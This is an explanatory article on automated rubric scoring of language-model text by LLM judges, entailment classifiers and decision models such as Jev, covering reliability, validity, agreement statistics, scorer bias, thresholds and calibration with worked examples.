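# Automated rubric scoring of language-model text with zero-shot classifiers: reliability, validity and scorer bias

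## What is being measured when a model scores text against a rubric?

Automated rubric scoring uses a language model or a text classifier to grade another model's writing against a written list of criteria. Developers use the scores to compare models, to track one model across versions, and as a reward signal in training. They need these scores because much of what language models write has no answer key. A program can check a sum and a test suite can check code, but neither can check a summary, a literature review or a reply to a patient who describes chest pain. Many different replies to that patient would be good, with few exact words in common, and a single reply can be accurate but badly explained. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes much of the spread of rubrics to this gap between tasks that a program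 can verify and tasks that it cannot.

The generator is the model that wrote the text, and the scorer is the model that grades it. The scorer is either an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to write a verdict, or a zero-shot classifier, which picks among labels and writes nothing. Human graders read some of the same texts, usually a small sample because their time is expensive. Researchers check the scorer against the graders' verdicts, which are called human labels.

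### Rubrics and criteria

With a holistic rubric, the scorer gives the text one overall grade, while with an analytic rubric, the scorer judges each criterion separately and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. Chen and colleagues add a finer-grained type, the atomic rubric, in which each criterion is a small proposition that is either true or false of the text.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, works in this atomic way. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with positive points for things a good reply does and negative points for things it must avoid. According to *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026), the scorer answers yes or no to each criterion, and the final score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points. An invented rubric for the patient with chest pain might have four criteria: tells the patient to call an ambulance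 now (+10), asks about breathlessness (+4), uses plain language (+2), and suggests waiting until morning (−8). A reply that tells the patient in plain language to call an ambulance now, and does nothing else on the list, earns 12 of 16 possible points, or 0.75. If the scorer wrongly decides that it also asked about breathlessness, the same reply scores 1.0.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for automated rubric scoring, distinguishes binary, ordinal and nominal criteria. Binary criteria are yes/no questions, ordinal criteria have ordered levels (such as helpfulness from 1 to 5), and nominal criteria have unordered labels (such as whether the reply answers, refuses, or asks for clarification). The form of a criterion determines which agreement statistics make sense.

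A zero-shot scorer receives a description of the criterion but no graded examples. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how much examples help on 819 yes/no decisions about university students' chemistry answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 78.0% of the decisions with no examples and on 80.7% with five. A much smaller classifier that other researchers had trained on graded answers to the same exam reached 86.8%. Zero-shot scoring was the least accurate of the three, but it can apply a new criterion as soon as someone has written it down.

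### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a text's score stays when only incidental conditions change, such as the day or the run. Validity is how well the score reflects the quality it is named after. For example, a scorer that counts words is perfectly reliable because it always gives the same text the same number. If that number is labelled "helpfulness", however, the score is not valid, because it measures length.

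Word counts give some indication of an essay's quality. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) reported a correlation of 0.32 between the length of 272 school essays and teachers' judgements of their overall quality. Page used the word "trin" for an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt choice of words. He called a feature that a computer can measure and that tends to accompany the trin, such as the share of uncommon words, a "prox". A prox can predict grades well across ordinary essays and still fail on an essay by someone who has learned to pad. A language model uses far more of the text than Page's programs could, but its score is still a prox, and how closely it matches the trin has to be tested.

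A model can score text consistently without scoring it accurately. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 LLM judges pairs of answers and asked which was better. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test–retest reliability of at least 0.95 but also a marked tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the pair. A judge that always chose the answer shown first would be perfectly consistent. The same problem occurs with rubrics. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times each on the five criteria of the national school-leaving exam. Averaging the repeated scores made a judge's results more consistent but no more accurate.

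Human labels also contain measurement error. When eight English teachers rated each of 256 essays in Page's project, the reliability of their pooled ratings was 0.85 for mechanics but only 0.72 for creativity. Page concluded that the program's apparent weakness on creativity was mostly due to the unreliability of the ratings it had to predict. A scorer may therefore disagree with human graders because of its own errors or theirs, and the graders' errors grow as the criterion becomes more subjective.

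### What a score depends on

A score depends on the text, the criterion and the scorer, so when two generators receive different scores, the gap may come from the scorer.

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a general chatbot benchmark, and then grade all the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the mean scores of the three strongest generators.

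| Generator | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| GPT minus Claude | −0.05 | −0.25 | +0.76 | +0.09 | −0.03 |

Three different models rank first, depending on the judge. Claude leads GPT by a quarter of a point when Llama is the judge, but GPT leads Claude by three quarters of a point when GPT is the judge. In both cases the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores do not overlap, so more questions of the same kind would be unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

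Claude's score is 1.15 points lower when GPT grades it than when Llama does, while GPT's own score is 0.14 lower. If GPT were simply a stricter scorer than Llama, all the generators would lose about the same amount and their order would stay the same. A uniform offset, the average amount by which a scorer grades too high or too low, distorts comparisons between scores from different scorers. If the offset varies with the generator, it also distorts comparisons within one scorer, and it can't be detected from that scorer's output alone.

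MT-Bench uses a single overall grade, and a more specific rubric may help. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations with criteria such as empathy and safety, four of Zhu and colleagues' five judges ranked the generators in the same order. The size of the gaps varied widely across those four judges, with Claude's lead over GPT ranging from 0.16 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale.

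Yes/no criteria do not remove the problem either. Rao and Callison-Burch scored three "deep research" systems, which search the literature and write a report, on 65 questions with 931 binary criteria. OpenAI's system met a weighted 62.0% of the criteria according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.1% according to Gemini 3 Flash. This 15-point difference is more than twice the lead of Google's system over OpenAI's under either judge. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but the top system's lead was statistically significant only with Claude as judge.

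The share of variation in scores that reflects the text itself differs widely between criteria. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different companies the same 1,946 transcripts of executives answering analysts' questions, with identical definitions and scales for thirteen measures. On average, 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts on which the models agreed. Another 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32% from models differing in how they scored particular transcripts, a figure that also includes any random noise. The share from differences between transcripts was 74% for sentiment and 13% for integrity. It was lowest, at 4%, for a measure with an explicit rule: count the specific names, dates and amounts in the text and divide by its length. Precise wording evidently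 does not guarantee that models carry out an instruction in the same way. The texts were human speech, and the models were inexpensive ones chosen in November 2025. Newer models disagreed less, but still substantially.

A study that uses one scorer cannot make this division. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for tests made of yes/no items. Applied to one judge's verdicts under one prompt, KR-20 describes the spread of the responses and the rubric items. Because the judge never varies, the data cannot show how much the judge matters, even if the coefficient is reported as "judge reliability".

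### Statistics of agreement

The simplest way to compare a scorer with human graders is percent agreement, the share of verdicts on which they match. When one verdict is much more common than the other, percent agreement can be high even for a scorer that ignores the text. If human graders mark 90 of 100 criteria as met, a scorer that answers "met" every time agrees with them on 90 of the 100.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall proportions of verdicts but handed them out at random. Then

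κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for worse. In the example, the humans mark "met" 90% of the time and the scorer does so 100% of the time, so they agree by chance on "met" with probability 0.9 × 1.0 and on "not met" with probability 0.1 × 0. The sum, pₑ, is 0.90, which equals pₒ, so kappa is 0.

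A second scorer might also label 90 criteria as met, but base its labels on the texts. If it correctly labels 85 of the 90 met criteria and 5 of the 10 unmet ones, its agreement is again 90%, so percent agreement does not distinguish it from the previous scorer. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that Cohen's method is one of several ways to estimate chance agreement, and that it has recently been criticized. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects that kappa can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even for a scorer that handles the rare label well. If a scorer is right on 90% of met criteria and 90% of unmet ones, for example, kappa is 0.80 when humans mark half of all criteria as met, 0.59 when they mark 90% as met, and 0.14 when they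 mark 99% as met. Balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on met and unmet criteria, is 0.90 in all three cases, and 0.50 for a scorer that always answers "met". The argument for balanced accuracy assumes that the human label is correct, which is often doubtful for open-ended text. Kappa is more natural there because it treats the human as a second fallible grader. In either case, kappa is hard to interpret unless the proportion of each label is also reported.

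On a criterion with ordered levels, plain kappa treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of texts that the human put at level i and the scorer at level j, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. The penalty is commonly quadratic, (i − j)², so it is 1 for a miss by one level and 16 for a miss by four. The choice of penalty can change how good a scorer appears. On the four ordinal criteria of a chatbot test set, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference level exactly only 38–58% of the time but came within one level 85–93% of the time. For one of those criteria, naturalness, the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.72. Nominal labels have no distances between them, so they need the unweighted form.

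Rank correlation drops the levels and asks only whether two sets of scores put the texts in the same order. Spearman's coefficient, when no scores are tied, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. A scorer that marks every essay exactly 100 points too low has a rank correlation of 1 with the human graders, which is fine for choosing the best essay and useless for deciding who passes. Ordinary correlation has the same limitation, and the errors it leaves out can be large. The twelve judges in Sunkavalli's study all had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on average, on a scale of 1,000.

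### Origins

Machine grading of prose began with student essays. Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, fitting thirty countable essay features to teachers' ratings. Language models became widely used to judge other models' open-ended answers in 2023, at first mostly with holistic grades. Explicit rubrics have since become common in benchmarks such as HealthBench and in reinforcement learning, where the rubric score is the reward the generator is trained to increase.

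## How does a zero-shot classifier turn a text into rubric scores?

A zero-shot scorer takes a text, a written criterion and a set of permitted answers. It gives each answer a probability or picks one answer, and a fixed rule converts the result into points. Entailment classifiers, language models whose output is read at a single token, LLM judges and decision models produce this result in different ways, but they can all use the same rule. The choice of rule alone can determine whether a text passes.

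### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier predicts whether one passage, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) used this in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* to assign labels for which they had no training examples. The text was the premise, and each label became a short hypothesis such as "this text is about sports". They trained the language model BERT on existing collections of premises and hypotheses, then applied it to each label in turn. In rubric scoring, the premise would be the reply to the patient with chest pain, and the hypothesis would be "This reply tells the patient to call an ambulance now".

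For each label k, the classifier computes a raw score eₖ for entailment and another, cₖ, for contradiction. There are two common ways to turn these into probabilities. One treats each label as a separate yes/no question:

pₖ = exp(eₖ) / (exp(eₖ) + exp(cₖ))

The other applies a single softmax across the labels, which makes their probabilities sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The table applies both formulas to invented scores for two replies.

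| Reply | Label | Entailment | Contradiction | Separate yes/no | One softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | polite | 3 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| A | clear | 3 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| A | sarcastic | −2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B | polite | −2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| B | clear | −3 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| B | sarcastic | −3 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Reply A is both polite and clear, but the softmax splits the probability between the two labels, so each gets only 0.50. None of the labels fits reply B, yet the softmax gives "polite" 0.58 because the other two fit even worse. A softmax suits a nominal criterion, for which exactly one label must apply. Most rubric items can be true together or all false, so each needs a separate question. Yin and colleagues made the same distinction. Where several labels could apply, they kept every label that the classifier marked as entailed, and assigned "none" if it marked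 no labels.

The wording of the hypothesis can have a large effect on accuracy, even when a person would accept the wordings as equivalent. On ten topics, one of Yin and colleagues' classifiers was right 44.9% of the time when the hypothesis contained the label's name and 14.5% when it contained the label's dictionary definition.

### Next-token probabilities

A generative language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest way to classify with such a model is to let it write the label. *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (Puri and Catanzaro, 2019) describes a GPT-2 model trained to do this, which occasionally wrote a label that was not on the list. It could, for example, combine "Education & Reference" and "Science & Mathematics" into "Education & Mathematics".

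Restricting the answer removes this problem. A program gives each permitted answer a one-token code, such as Yes and No or the letters A to E. It puts the text, the criterion and the codes into a prompt, and reads the model's probabilities at the point where the answer would begin. It then ignores all other tokens and rescales the rest:

pₖ = P(code k) / Σⱼ P(code j)

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.60, No 0.20 and all other tokens together 0.20, rescaling Yes and No to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The model generates no text, so getting these probabilities takes one pass through the network.

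Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, describe open-source software that reads decisions from open language models in this way. They call the denominator the answer mass (0.80 in the example) and use it to check the set-up. With gpt-oss, their prompt ended just before the point where the model gives its answer. The answer mass was 0.000, but the rescaled answers still looked plausible. Rescaling always produces probabilities that sum to 1, so the final scores would not have revealed the fault.

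Even a correct set-up is biased by the order of the options. When Zhang and colleagues reversed a list of 20 options, the answer changed on about 33% of items, averaged over eleven models. To reduce this bias, they ask the question K times for K options, rotating the list each time, and average the log probabilities of each option. Suppose that the raw score of option i in position j is cᵢ + bⱼ, where cᵢ depends on the content and bⱼ on the position. Every option appears in every position once, so the position effects cancel exactly when the averages are compared. Real models follow this formula only roughly. After averaging, reversing the list still changed 14% of answers on one 20-option task and 18% on another. On a yes/no task, the figure fell from 18% to zero because the average already includes both possible orders. The method requires K passes instead of one.

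Models also tend to favour some codes regardless of the text, such as Yes over No. AnyJev can correct for this by dividing by a power of the model's average answer on earlier texts. If a model's average for Yes is 0.70, the correction lowers a new reading of 0.75 to 0.61 at the strength Zhang and colleagues chose. The correction assumes that the true labels are not too lopsided, and it lowers accuracy when they are. This is a risk in rubric scoring, because a high average may just mean that most replies meet the criterion.

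### Written verdicts

An LLM judge receives much the same prompt but writes its answer as text, usually with reasons, and a program extracts the verdict. The judge generates each token in a separate pass through the network, and each token depends on the ones before it. The reasons can therefore affect the verdict only if the judge writes them first.

A model that writes out its answer can work through intermediate steps, such as listing the symptoms that a reply asks about before deciding whether it asks about enough of them. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, a review of the first 28 papers on Jev and similar models, cite earlier findings that answer-only formats can hurt performance on tasks that benefit from such steps. They also cite evidence that first-token probabilities can disagree with the answer the same model would go on to write, so a text's score can depend on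 which of the two a researcher uses.

Written reasons also help a person check a verdict, for instance by pointing to the sentence that supposedly meets the criterion. But they are not a reliable record of how the model reached the verdict, because a language model's justification for a decision is not guaranteed to be accurate (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*).

A written verdict comes without a probability, but a researcher can ask for one. *General Decision Models* (2026) used a prompt that required a probability for every option and forbade explanations. The model generates these numbers as text, and they may not match the probabilities it used to generate that text.

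### Decision models

TypeSafe AI, a start-up, released Jev in September 2026. A request to Jev contains a text, called the "state", and one or more questions with their permitted answers. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. According to Tang and Zheng, models of this type evaluate each question independently of the answers to the others, so a single request can include a reply and its whole rubric.

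There are three types of question. "Noul", TypeSafe's name for yes/no questions, is short for Bernoulli, the probability distribution for events with two outcomes. The last column gives the share of 2,170 public software projects that used each type, as counted in *Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026).

| Question type | What Jev returns | Possible criterion | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noul | Probability that a statement is true | The reply asks about breathlessness | 72.2% |
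| Choice | Probability of each option, and the most probable option | The reply answers, refuses or asks for clarification | 81.0% |
| Score | Probability of each level, and a position on the scale | Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 45.4% |

Similar models followed within weeks. In October, Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, compared Jev with Perplexity's Decider, Microsoft's Decision 1 and two versions of Clef. Google announced its own service in November, and Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, advertise up to 1,000 questions in one pass.

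TypeSafe has not published Jev's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its architecture, its training data or the reward used to train it. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), describes a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Almeida also gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and says that Jev "can't hallucinate". The format prevents Jev from giving an answer that is not on the list, but Jev can still choose a wrong one. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the textbook version of the problem, but wrong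 in all 500 responses to an adapted version. Its mean confidence in those wrong answers was about 95%.

Open models can produce the same kind of output. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) labelled the options with letters and read the next-token probabilities of ordinary language models. Their test has 2,352 questions and combines accuracy and calibration into one score. An unmodified Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6, and Jev scored 80.1. After training on 261,561 example decisions, Gemma scored 89.0. The result does not reveal how Jev works, but it shows that a model can match Jev on such questions without a special architecture or reinforcement learning. Geuter and colleagues list Perplexity's model among the open systems that use this format. The next section examines how accurate and well calibrated such models are on real rubric criteria.

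### Most probable level and expected level

On a criterion with ordered levels, the scorer's output is a probability for each level. Suppose that a scorer gives a reply's helpfulness these probabilities:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The most probable level is

k* = arg maxₖ pₖ

which is 4. The expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities:

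E = Σₖ k pₖ = 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.7

Jev's Score questions return the expected level but number the levels from 0, so Jev would report 2.7 for the same probabilities.

The most probable level can jump when the probabilities change only slightly. For example, moving 0.08 of the probability from level 4 to level 5 can change the most probable level from 4 to 5 while raising the expected level only from 3.70 to 3.78. The expected level therefore keeps information that the most probable level discards when comparing generators over many texts.

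The expected level treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the descriptions of the levels may not justify. It also doesn't show how the probability is spread. A scorer that puts 0.325 on level 1 and 0.675 on level 5 also produces 3.7, even though it gives levels 2 to 4 no probability. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore report the probabilities and Jev's confidence alongside the score. Confidence measures how tightly the probability clusters around the most probable level. In the helpfulness example, the average distance from level 4 is 0.8 levels. If the probability were spread evenly, the average distance from the middle of the scale would be 1.2 levels, so the confidence is 1 − 0.8/1.2, or 0.33.

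Small irrelevant influences also shift the expected level. Imperatrice and colleagues had Jev choose a sentence for shoplifting, on a scale from 3 to 9 months, after a line stating the sum of two dice. The mean implied sentence was 6.34 months when the dice summed to 2 and 6.81 months when they summed to 12.

Temperature scaling, a common way to make a model less overconfident, can change the expected level even though it never changes which level is most probable. It divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the expected level in the example drops from 3.7 to 3.4 because the probabilities move closer to an even spread. Expected levels from before and after temperature scaling are therefore not directly comparable.

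### Thresholds

A yes/no criterion needs a threshold, the probability at which the scorer's answer counts as "met". A threshold of 0.5 is the usual default. Raising it produces fewer false positives and more misses, and the best compromise depends on the cost of each. If a miss costs four times as much as a false positive, the two expected costs are 4p for marking the criterion unmet and 1 − p for marking it met. They are equal at p = 0.2, so a criterion that detects dangerous advice might use 0.2 instead of 0.5. In general,

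threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

This formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) cites evidence that Jev's yes/no probabilities rank cases well but that 0.5 is a poor cutoff between yes and no. A researcher can then choose a threshold using texts with human labels, but should measure agreement with human labels on different texts, because a threshold will look better on the texts used to choose it.

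An ordered scale can also need a threshold. Suppose the reply in the helpfulness example passes if it reaches level 4. The same scorer output can then produce a pass or a fail, depending on the rule applied to it. The reply passes if the rule uses its most probable level, which is 4, but fails if the rule uses its expected level, which is 3.7. If the rule uses the probability that the reply is at level 4 or above, which is 0.65, the reply passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7.

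Users can also easily apply a threshold to the wrong number. For a Choice question with n options, Jev's confidence is (n × pₘₐₓ − 1) / (n − 1), where pₘₐₓ is the largest probability. With two options, a largest probability of 0.75 gives a confidence of only 0.50, and a confidence threshold of 0.75 requires a probability of 0.875. Geuter and colleagues' software creates a different problem by moving every yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. Any threshold in that range therefore has the same effect as 0.5.

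When a probability is close to the threshold, a person or a stronger model can instead review the case. In Geuter and colleagues' version, when confidence is low, the original language model writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning, the decision model reads them and answers again, and the software averages the two results.

### Weighted totals

The last step combines the criteria. If wᵢ stands for the points of criterion i, and xᵢ is 1 when the scorer marks it as met and 0 otherwise, the HealthBench rule becomes

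S = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ)

A rubric might have criteria worth +5, +3 and +2 and a penalty of 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. A reply that meets the first and third criteria, fails the second and recommends an unsafe dose scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 3/10. If the scorer misses the unsafe dose, the reply scores 7/10.

A "met" verdict on a penalty lowers the total score. A scorer that answers "met" too readily adds undeserved points on positive criteria and wrongly deducts points on penalties. A scorer that overlooks things in the text fails to apply points and deductions that it should. Two scorers with the same percent agreement can therefore push totals in opposite directions, and one error on a heavily weighted criterion can outweigh several on lightly weighted ones.

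Using the probabilities directly makes these jumps smaller. If the probabilities are calibrated, replacing each xᵢ with the probability pᵢ gives the expected total, even when the criteria are related. Suppose the scorer gives the positive criteria probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and the penalty 0.45. The total is 0.70 with a threshold of 0.5, and (4.5 + 1.2 + 1.6 − 1.8)/10, or 0.55, with probabilities. If the penalty's probability rises to 0.55, the thresholded total falls to 0.30 but the expected total falls only to 0.51. However, the expected total no longer shows whether the reply recommended an unsafe dose, which may be what a developer most needs to know.

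Criteria scored in levels must be converted to a common scale before they can be added to the total. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, an expected level of 3.7 earns (3.7 − 1) / 4 = 0.675 of the available points.

### Scoring language models for personality

In an early study, *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) used an entailment classifier to score text written by language models. They prompted the models 30 times with each of 50 statements, such as "I don't talk a lot", from a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, emotional stability and openness. The classifier then judged whether each continuation was "characterized by" a trait.

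Karra and colleagues paired each trait with its opposite, such as extraversion with introversion, and had the classifier divide the probability between the two labels. They had considered asking about each trait separately, but a low probability would have been ambiguous, since a text might show the opposite trait or have nothing to do with it. They rescaled the trait's probability p to a score from 1 to 5, which is equivalent to 1 + 4p. In the paper's 2023 revision, the median agreeableness score was 4.41 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3.41 for GPT-2.

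These scores mean something different from questionnaire scores. A person scores 5 on a questionnaire by choosing "very accurate" for statements about themselves, whereas a text scores close to 5 when the classifier strongly favours one label over its opposite, which can happen when the sign of the trait is mild but unmistakable. A score of 3 means that the classifier favours neither label, but doesn't show whether the text is balanced, contradictory or irrelevant. Karra and colleagues found that long documents mostly scored close to 3, and suggested that such documents mix conflicting traits with sentences that express none. For GPT-2's responses, the distribution of scores also changed depending on whether they scored the whole response, its first sentence, or each sentence separately.

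The prompts influence the scores. GPT-2 continued "I don't talk a lot" with a sentence about being "more of an introvert", which is weak evidence of a lasting disposition because it follows naturally from the prompt. When GPT-2 wrote without the questionnaire, its scores closely resembled those of the kind of web text it was trained on, but the questionnaire moved them away from the web text's scores, most of all for extraversion.

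Karra and colleagues tried to change the models' personalities, which provides a partial test of the scores. They trained GPT-2 further on human answers that showed a high level of one trait. Training on agreeable answers lowered its agreeableness score from 3.41 to 3.33. Training on extraverted answers raised its extraversion score from 3.07 to 3.39, but training on open-minded answers raised it more, to 3.63. Either the training did not instil the intended traits or the classifier could not distinguish them. The study reports no human grading of the generated texts, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

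The scores can still show that a classifier scores the output of two models differently under the same prompts. A difference of a full point between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-2 on agreeableness is a good reason to read some of the texts. The scores do not support the paper's advice, which is to use LLaMA for mental-health chatbots because of its high emotional stability. LLaMA's median on that trait was 3.76, slightly below GPT-3.5-Turbo's 3.79, and no one had checked whether people would find either model's text emotionally stable.

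## How well do zero-shot classifiers handle fine-grained labels?

Researchers have tested decision models much more thoroughly than Karra and colleagues' personality classifier. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran Jev on 37 public datasets with reference labels. They wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from outside the test data, and then left it unchanged. The 346,009 requests cost less than $10. The team also sent the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the answers from the next-token probabilities.

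Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets and higher than Gemma on all of them. But Jev's and Qwen's scores were usually close, and they varied much more between datasets than between the two models.

### Accuracy on different label sets

Most of the datasets ask for exactly one label per text, so accuracy is a fair summary. GoEmotions is different, because a comment can have any of 28 emotion labels and most comments have only one or two, so a scorer that always answered "no" would have high accuracy. Researchers therefore use F1, which combines precision (the share of the scorer's "yes" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the scorer finds):

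F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the individual labels, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

| Dataset | Task | Measure | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment, 2 labels | Accuracy | 0.964 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| SST-5 | Sentiment, 5 levels | Accuracy | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.528 |
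| Emotion | One of 6 emotions | Accuracy | 0.585 | 0.571 | 0.569 |
| Banking77 | One of 77 customer requests | Accuracy | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.670 |
| CLINC150 | One of 151 user intents | Accuracy | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.683 |
| GoEmotions | Any of 28 emotions | Macro-F1 | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.211 |

Jev can tell a positive film review from a negative one about 96% of the time, but it picks the right one of five sentiment levels only 58% of the time. Accuracy seems to depend more on how clearly the labels differ than on how many there are, since Jev was far more accurate with 151 intents than with six emotions. Neighbouring sentiment levels overlap. The six-emotion labels come from hashtags, which are an unreliable guide to what a text expresses, so some of the errors on that dataset may be errors in the reference labels.

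The high scores should also be read with some caution, because TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data. On MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, Jev was more accurate in calculation-heavy subjects than in the others (94.3% against 91.3%), while both open models were less accurate in those subjects. Deußer and colleagues think Jev most likely saw MMLU questions in training. It may also have seen other older English-language benchmarks, including those for sentiment.

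### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

A low F1 can mean that a scorer's scores don't separate texts with the label from texts without it, or only that its threshold is in the wrong place. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, helps distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

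Jev's average AUROC on the 28 emotions was high (0.873) despite its low macro-F1 (0.243). When Deußer and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each emotion, using 1,000 examples from outside the test data, macro-F1 rose to 0.353. The median threshold was 0.86, far above the usual 0.5. Tuning helped even more on a dataset of unfair clauses in terms of service, where the AUROC was 0.994. Micro-F1, which pools the verdicts on all labels before computing F1, rose from 0.499 to 0.748. But a new threshold can't fix a poor ranking. On the task of finding void clauses in German consumer contracts, the AUROC was only 0.784, and F1 was 0.204 after tuning.

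Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. Deußer and colleagues sorted the predictions into 15 bands by stated probability and averaged the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |p_b − f_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in band b, n is the total number, p_b is the mean stated probability in the band, and f_b is how often the predicted outcome was true. For Jev's Choice questions, the ECE was 0.028 over 22 datasets combined, but 0.279 on the six-emotion dataset. Jev was generally worst calibrated where it was least accurate, so a good overall ECE is weak evidence of good calibration on a new and difficult criterion.

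Jev overestimated how often labels applied on datasets with many possible labels per text. Its mean probability of yes was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the true answers were yes. Qwen and Gemma also over-reported labels on these datasets. On eight datasets with a single yes/no question, Jev's mean probability of yes was too low, at 46.5% compared with 51.8% of true answers.

### Why scorers over-report rare labels

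Jev answers each question separately, so its answer about whether a comment expresses joy does not depend on whether it has also found amusement, excitement and optimism. Its answers also do not take into account that human annotators usually chose only one or two labels. A trained classifier learns from its examples how common each label is in the dataset, but Jev does not have this information.

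Suppose that 2% of a generator's replies give a certain kind of dangerous advice. A scorer catches 90% of these replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 replies, it makes these decisions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not dangerous | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The scorer flags 6.7% of replies as dangerous, more than three times the true rate, and only 18 of its 67 flags (27%) are correct. False positives outnumber correct flags because harmless replies are 49 times as common as dangerous ones.

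The same numbers show why a scorer can be overconfident about rare labels. A flag is 18 times as likely on a dangerous reply as on a harmless one (0.90 / 0.05). If half of all replies were dangerous, a flagged reply would have a 95% chance of being dangerous. Because only 2% are, the chance is 27%. Without the true rate, a scorer cannot make this adjustment. Jev's probabilities also come in steps of 0.01, and Tang and Zheng note that this limits how precisely it can express the probability of a rare label.

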